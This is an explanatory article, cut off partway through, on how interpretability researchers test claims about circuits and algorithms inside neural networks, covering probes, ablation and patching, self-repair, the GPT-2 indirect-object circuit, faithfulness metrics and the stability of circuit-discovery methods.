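# How claims about hidden structure in neural networks are tested, and what they presuppose

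## What does it mean to say that a network contains an algorithm?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a person wrote. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Researchers in this field report finding features, circuits, algorithms, world models and plans inside networks. These are all claims about hidden structure, which nobody designed and nobody can read directly off the numbers, so researchers have to infer it from experiments. What the experiments can establish depends partly on choices researchers make beforehand, such as which parts of the network to examine and which algorithms to look for.

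### The parts of a network

A network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and a layer's activations form a vector called the hidden state. Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

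Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a hidden state for every token at every layer. Each layer typically has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block contains several attention heads, each of which carries information from some token positions to others. The MLP is a small network of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately.

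Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any internal value. To locate the remaining difficulty, they use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical realisation of those steps. Researchers know essentially everything about the lowest level of a neural network, which consists of matrix multiplications running on hardware, but claims about features, circuits and algorithms mostly concern the middle level.

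### Function and algorithm

A network's function pairs each input with an output, and its algorithm is the procedure it uses to get from one to the other, including the intermediate values. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the difference with a network that has three inputs, a hidden layer of three neurons and one output, and that adds three numbers without error. Its function is a+b+c, but it could compute this in several ways. Given 1, 3 and 5, it might compute (a+b)+c, passing through 4 on the way to 9, or a+(b+c), passing through 8. It might also hold the three numbers separately and add them in a single step, without computing any pairwise sum.

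These procedures agree on every input, so no test of outputs can show which one the network uses. This is a more serious problem than a limited test set. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input–output pairs from a finite test set, and they note that results on such a set do not guarantee any particular mechanism. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give an example. A language model that refuses a request may be responding to the request's toxicity, or merely to the mention of a demographic group. The two mechanisms can agree on the tested requests and differ on new ones, so a larger test set might reveal which one the model uses. For the adding network, even testing every triple of numbers would reveal nothing about the intermediate step.

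For a perfect adder, the distinction matters little in practice until somebody modifies the network or gives it numbers it can't add perfectly. Suppose it computes a+b first and does so badly when both are large. It will then go wrong on large a and b whatever the value of c, whereas a network with the same weakness that computes b+c first will go wrong on large b and c. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly separate two standards for an explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

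### When a system implements an algorithm

Matching intermediate values requires a translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. Philosophers of mind encountered the resulting difficulty long before interpretability researchers did, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Putnam himself in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition rules out almost nothing, because if any mapping is allowed, including one drawn up after the fact, almost any sufficiently complicated object implements almost any computation.

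David Chalmers replied that the system must have parts whose causal relations mirror the structure of the computation. Geiger and colleagues build on this reply. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if, once the network's activations are translated into suitable variables, interventions on the algorithm's variables have counterparts in the network with corresponding effects. They state explicitly that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed.

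Whether a search finds an algorithm can depend on that class, as it did for a network they discuss, which judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs, or differ in both). The obvious algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find this algorithm when they treated groups of neurons as its variables. They found it in the same network when they rotated the coordinate axes of the hidden state, so that a variable could lie along a combination of neurons.

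### What a probe shows

Researchers can look for an intermediate value in a network's hidden states by training a probe, a small classifier or regression model that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. If the three hidden neurons in the adding network simply copy a, b and c, a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of activations, can read a+b perfectly with the weights 1, 1 and 0. Another can read b+c with the weights 0, 1 and 1. Both probes succeed because the hidden state determines these sums, even though the network never computes or uses either one.

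Another doubt is that a probe with more capacity might be accurate because of what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. By then, probes had predicted many grammatical properties from the hidden states of language models with high accuracy, and researchers often took this as evidence that the models encode grammar. Hewitt and Liang observed that if a hidden state preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

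Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task unrelated to grammar. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can master this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

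A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the identity of the word is easier to pick up from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe exploits this. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials, rather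 than to thermometers, as earlier writers had.

The control task itself assumes that a random labelling cannot be encoded in the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. The paper tests a method that obtains the property by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on a random labelling, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By the control-task standard, that gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection has force because a hidden state that identifies a word also determines whatever label someone has attached to that word. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the hidden states, so that a probe's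 complexity counts against it.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) still uses control probes, but it shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which removes the fixed link between word and label that Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Such a gap is good evidence that the hidden states carry the property in an accessible form.

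Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition but not for the second. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about which parts might matter. Evidence of use comes from interventions such as ablation, which removes a part's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input.

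### Two ways to search

An explanation of a network's behaviour has to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts research methods by which of these they identify first.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that leads from input to output and reproduces the behaviour of interest without the rest of the network. One measure of success is the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. After finding a circuit, researchers interpret its parts, for example by collecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly. In the adding network, this search might show that one hidden neuron is idle and that the other two suffice. Researchers would then have to work out what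 those two neurons compute.

In the "what-then-where" approach, a researcher first proposes an algorithm, such as (a+b)+c, and then searches the network's hidden states for one place that corresponds to a+b and another that corresponds to c. To test the match, the researcher replaces the intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. The share of trials in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal foundation for that theory.

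Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between identifying the roles of given components and identifying components for given roles. They argue for starting from the network because it may rely on concepts that no human has thought of, which a search for familiar concepts will miss. The argument for starting from an algorithm is that it makes definite predictions about what each intervention will do. In practice, researchers mix the two strategies. A typical circuit study nominally starts from the network, but as Sharkey and colleagues note, a person has already decided what counts as the task.

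### What a study fixes before it begins

Both strategies need several decisions before the first measurement.

| Decision | Where-then-what | What-then-where |
|---|---|---|
| Units of analysis | The parts that a circuit may include or leave out, such as attention heads and MLPs | The activations in which the search may place a variable |
| Form of encoding | Enters when researchers assign meanings to a part's activations | Enters at the outset, as a limit on the permitted translations |
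| Input distribution | The inputs that define the task, often with altered versions for comparison | The pairs of inputs between which values are exchanged |
| Candidate algorithms | Whatever descriptions the interpreter can think of | An explicit list, often very short |
| Pass mark | An acceptable circuit error | An acceptable IIA |

Sharkey and colleagues argue that a network does not divide naturally into the units of its architecture, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several apparently unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer. Effort also affects which units researchers choose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers can check neurons one at a time, but need an additional trained tool to find a meaningful direction that combines many neurons.

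The choice of inputs can decide a result without anyone noticing. If c is zero in every test case, a network that ignores c will pass a test of whether it adds three numbers. Averaging over inputs can hide a similar problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits approximated a model well on average over a whole task but poorly on individual inputs.

Méloux and colleagues report that there is no systematic method for choosing which candidate algorithms to test, and that earlier work proposed a few by hand. Even once an algorithm is chosen, Stanford AI Lab describes the number of places where it might be found in the network as astronomically large, so researchers use probes and other heuristics to narrow the search. How closely an explanation must fit the network depends on what it is for. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee requires a much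 closer fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision.

These decisions rest on two broader assumptions. According to Méloux and colleagues, the field assumes that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes this algorithm. Engineers can often delete many of a network's connections with little loss of performance, which gives this view some support. But this does not show that people can understand what the remaining connections do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and they argue that interpretability research is intractable otherwise.

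### Presupposed and tested structure

A study tests a structure if some possible result of its experiments would have counted against that structure. It presupposes a structure if it takes that structure for granted whatever the results. A study usually does both. Suppose a researcher intervenes on a particular neuron in the adding network to find out whether it carries a+b. The experiment tests that claim, but it presupposes that single neurons are the right units and that the inputs tried are representative.

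Because of this mixture, a negative result is ambiguous. If the intervention fails, the network may not compute a+b, or it may compute a+b and spread the result over several neurons. The network that compares pairs of objects did contain the algorithm, but the search failed because it looked among groups of neurons, which were the wrong units. One study can test what another presupposes, as happened when researchers tried rotated axes. Some methods make the presupposition harder to see. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, appears to find structure without prior assumptions, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one has already accepted that features are linear and rarely active.

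A positive result is consistent with the presuppositions but does not confirm them, and it does not rule out algorithms that nobody tested. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on one very small network, and both passed with a perfect score.

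## How do researchers show that a part of a network is used?

Ablation and activation patching can provide evidence that a network uses a part, which probes cannot. As in lesion studies in neuroscience, disabling a part that matters for a behaviour should damage that behaviour. However, the result also depends on what researchers put in place of the removed activation and on how the rest of the network responds.

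Much of this work tests models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues this one with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers often measure this behaviour by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

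### Replacing an activation

The measured effect of an intervention is a difference between two runs of the network:

effect = Y(x; a ← a′) − Y(x)

Y(x) is the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the network processes input x without intervention. Y(x; a ← a′) is the same measure when the researcher replaces one part's activation a with a′ and lets everything after it run as usual. If replacing a head's activation lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2.

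Zero ablation sets a′ to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the first study to analyse the Mary-and-John behaviour in detail, objects that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may rely on a head's average activation as a constant offset. Suppose a head always produces a number between 9 and 11, and a later layer subtracts 10 from it. After zero ablation, the subtraction gives −10 instead of the usual value between −1 and 1. The output may get much worse even if the head carries no information relevant to the task.

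Mean ablation replaces the part's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. Resample ablation inserts the activation the part produced on one other input, which makes it the same operation as activation patching. The inserted value is at least one the part really produces, but the result depends on which input the researcher draws.

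### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Activation patching usually pairs a clean input with a corrupted one, which has the same form but calls for a different answer. Researchers can run the network on the clean input and insert an activation from the corrupted run. If the network no longer gives the right answer, the part whose activation they replaced was necessary on that input, given that everything else kept working. They can also run the network on the corrupted input and insert an activation from the clean run. If the network now gives the clean input's answer, that activation was sufficient, given whatever the rest of the network still supplied.

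Researchers can test a whole circuit by patching either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) set out the four combinations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

| Input | Activations replaced | Expected result if the circuit is right | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
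| Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean values | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Clean | All others, with corrupted values | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | All others, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

The stricter test of sufficiency is to corrupt every connection outside the circuit, so that information from the clean input can reach the output only through the circuit. In the less strict test, researchers insert clean activations into the circuit's parts, and the clean signal can then travel onward through connections that the circuit does not include.

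A test that removes one part at a time can miss redundant parts. Suppose two heads each produce 5 on a clean input and 0 when ablated, and the output is the larger of the two values. Ablating either head alone leaves the output at 5, so each head appears irrelevant, but ablating both reduces the output to 0. Starting from a corrupted run in which both heads produce 0, patching a clean activation into either head restores the output to 5. Together, the ablation and patching results show that each head is sufficient for an output of 5 but neither is necessary.

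If the output were the smaller of the two values, the results would reverse. Ablating either head would remove the output, and restoring only one would have no effect. The effects of single heads also don't add up when the heads differ in strength. If they produce 5 and 3 and the output is the larger value, ablating the stronger head lowers the output by only 2, although that head supplied all of it in the normal run. Testing every combination would solve the problem, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there would be 2 to the power of 144 sets to test.

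### Direct effects and path patching

Each head and MLP in a transformer adds its output to the hidden state, which all later parts take as input. A head can therefore affect the prediction directly, through its own contribution to the final hidden state, or indirectly, by changing what later parts compute. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which combines both routes. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the head's output and hold the outputs of all other parts at their values from the normal run.

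Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the path from one attention head, the sender, to a chosen receiver, which may be another head or the final output. The researcher first runs the network on an original input and on a new one and stores the activations. A third run uses the original input, but takes the sender's activation from the new input and freezes every other attention head at its original value. This run shows what the receiver would compute if only its input from the sender had changed. A fourth run uses the original input, gives the receiver this value and recomputes everything after it. If the logit difference falls sharply, the connection matters. The method recomputes the MLPs along the way, so a "direct" path may still pass through them.

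### Self-repair

In the example with two heads, the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is working. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that parts of a language model can also change what they do after an ablation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total effect of ablating it. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although it should be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

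McGrath and colleagues then measured every layer's direct contribution again after an ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed far more than before. They named this compensation the hydra effect. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

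A small model from the same paper shows how misleading this can be. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The term f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. In the normal run, x supplies the entire output. But if a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes u and the output stays the same, so the measured effect of ablating x is zero.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in individual heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it rarely made up for the whole loss. The amount varied widely from token to token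 for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some self-repair is a by-product of LayerNorm, which divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the hidden state, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other parts' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect, though they regard the figure as only a rough indication. Self-repair also comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

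Rushing and Nanda at first thought self-repair was a purpose-built backup system, but the LayerNorm result made them more cautious. An ablation can put a network into an internal state that no input would produce and that training has not prepared it for. Resampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a head's activation from one sentence may never occur together with the other heads' activations from another. Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping the LayerNorm factor fixed during an ablation, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the hidden state most.

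A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unused. Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can tolerate a good deal of self-repair, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they still rank near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Parts near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

### The indirect object identification circuit

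Wang and colleagues called the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three steps: it identifies the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

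Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Using path patching from every head to the logits, they identified three heads whose corruption sharply lowered the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary", so they draw their information from that position. Wang and colleagues fed other names through the heads' weights to check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then traced which earlier heads determine where the name movers attend, and which heads those depend on. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes.

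| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", detect the earlier one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
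| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues also examined what the S-inhibition heads transmit. They patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences to separate a signal about which name is repeated from a signal about where that name first appears. If each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, the logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. The model's output therefore depends more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it was. With both signals reversed, the logit for "John" was 3.16 higher than the logit for "Mary".

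Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might favor spare capacity. But dropout cannot explain every case, because DeepMind trained the model in the hydra study without it.

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. One of them, faithfulness, requires the circuit's average logit difference, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). To measure F(C), they used mean ablation to replace everything outside the circuit. The gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

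Redundancy makes this criterion too easy to meet. In the example with two equal heads, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's parts. If K is the one head in the circuit, the circuit's output drops to 0 while the model's stays at 5. The IOI circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class of them, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference.

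The minimality criterion tests whether a circuit needs each of its parts. A part v meets it if, for some set K of other parts, removing v and K together gives the circuit a clearly different score from removing K alone. Every head met this criterion, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit with half as many heads and without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation. Its incompleteness was easier to show, but both circuits did about equally badly under the search for damaging sets.

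The explanation did lead to a correct prediction, that if the model relies on repetition, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a similar sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

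### How the ablation affects the score

Miller and colleagues examined how much the 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Researchers running an ablation study have to choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate parts or the connections (edges) between them, what value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

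When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method for the IOI circuit, the recovered share of the logit difference ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The share rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and fell when they used resampled activations instead of averages or ablated at every token position. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. The test closest to this description gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

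Which circuit counts as correct can also depend on the inserted value. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a known program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but dispensable under resampling, which leaves it intact. Earlier work had judged three automatic search methods that rely on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three had fallen short. When judged against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

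Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences must include the parts that make the model output a name at all, while with mean ablation over similar sentences, it needs only the parts that determine which name. Readers therefore can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing how the ablation was done.

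They also found that the recovered share varied widely between individual prompts and occasionally reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes are mostly harmless. The score divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which is sometimes close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.2, the circuit recovers 2,000%, although both give the two names nearly equal logits. In their experiments, the worst scores came from prompts on which the model showed little effect, and the gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences tended to be smaller on those prompts. This addresses the concern about extreme scores, but not the finding that average scores change with the ablation.

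### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other subnetworks would achieve. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The other four were the IOI circuit; the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses a year later than a given one; and two circuits in small transformers, an induction circuit that continues a repeated pattern and a docstring circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

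Three of the tests are strict. The equivalence test measures whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance still depends statistically on the full model's, as it would if some relevant information had survived. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and compared the effect of removing one of its edges with the effect of removing each edge of the circuit.

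The compiled circuits passed the tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier result that every IOI head matters, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than edges and chose a favourable set K for each head.

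The four circuits fall short of the ideal, but they passed two more lenient tests that compared them with random parts of the model. All four were significantly more faithful than random circuits, and for IOI and greater-than this held even when the random circuits had 90% of the full model's edges. Removing a circuit also did more damage than removing an equally large random selection from the rest of the model.

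A circuit passes the strict test for equivalence or independence when the data fail to show a difference or a dependence, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so failures are more informative than passes.

### How much circuits vary

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Automatic methods score every edge in a network and keep the highest-scoring ones. Measuring the scores exactly requires a separate run for every edge and input, so most methods estimate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

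Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are. Even the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and repeated the search on each resample. For each pair of circuits, they measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

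Settings mattered even more. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, two variants of EAP-IG produced circuits for the greater-than task that had an overlap of only 0.086 but almost the same circuit error, 0.20 and 0.19. Such results fit the idea that different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well, though noise in the estimates could also produce them. Some of the instability may also reflect poor circuits. On the IOI task, the circuits from this model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so it would be surprising if they were stable.

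Wu and colleagues traced part of the noise to the way EAP-IG weights its steps. It treats an activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Their alternative multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's actual change in that step and then adds up the products:

score = Σ gradient(k) × (a(k+1) − a(k))

Here a(k) is the activation at step k. Circuits found this way overlapped across resampled data at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

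The circuit that researchers find can depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges between circuits from different groups. Méloux and colleagues had reported an average overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, patching in a circuit that should have favoured plural verbs made the model favour singular ones on a different prompt. They conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

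Sampling error limits comparisons of a circuit's faithfulness across variants of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether circuits found on one variant stay faithful on another. With test sets of 200 prompts, two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by a median of 5.6 percentage points through resampling alone, so a smaller drop between variants is weak evidence of a real difference. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats variation as a property of the model rather than a flaw in the method, and proposes measuring how well a model generalises by how consistent its circuit is across subtasks.

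### Comparing the methods

Studies that introduce a new search method often evaluate it in their own way, which makes the methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fix the tasks, the models and the corrupted inputs. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every part ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the full network. MIB measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The average distance of f from 1 across sizes is the circuit–model distance, for which lower is better. A separate measure, the area under the curve of f, rewards circuits that perform the task well even if they outdo the model.

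The table shows IOI results for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge in this circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Recovery of known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
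| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Across all tasks, the version of EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average, and Wu and colleagues still called EAP-IG the state of the art in June 2026. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen-2.5, and it recovered the known circuit less well than random scores did. One reason may be that it is slow, so the researchers had to use fewer examples. Another is that it removes one edge at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing many together, as with the two redundant heads. Learning a mask over all edges at once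 avoids this problem in principle, but it did not do best overall.

MIB evaluates circuits by replacing activations with ones from its corrupted inputs. Methods that used the same kind of ablation to search for circuits had an advantage over methods that used mean activations. MIB's ranking of methods therefore holds for this kind of ablation and may not carry over to others.

A second part of MIB compares methods for locating a single variable of a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to train a set of directions in the hidden state, performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. For two-digit addition, no method reliably found a variable that records whether to carry a one, and in the model Gemma-2 the results were at chance. The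 methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add numbers in some other way.

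## How can a whole hypothesised algorithm be tested at once?

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly without showing what its parts compute. Researchers with a specific algorithm in mind can run a more demanding test, because the algorithm also predicts how replacing an intermediate value should affect the output. Interchange interventions are based on inserting a value that should change the answer and checking that the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing is instead based on inserting a value that should make no difference and checking that it makes none.

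### Interchange interventions

Take again the network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesised algorithm computes a partial sum, S = a + b, keeps c separately, and then outputs S + c. The researcher also has to propose where the network holds S, for example in one particular hidden neuron. Stanford AI Lab describes the test, which has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. Both output 9, and in the algorithm S is 4.
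2. Run both on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. Both output 15, and S is 9. Record S and the neuron's activation.
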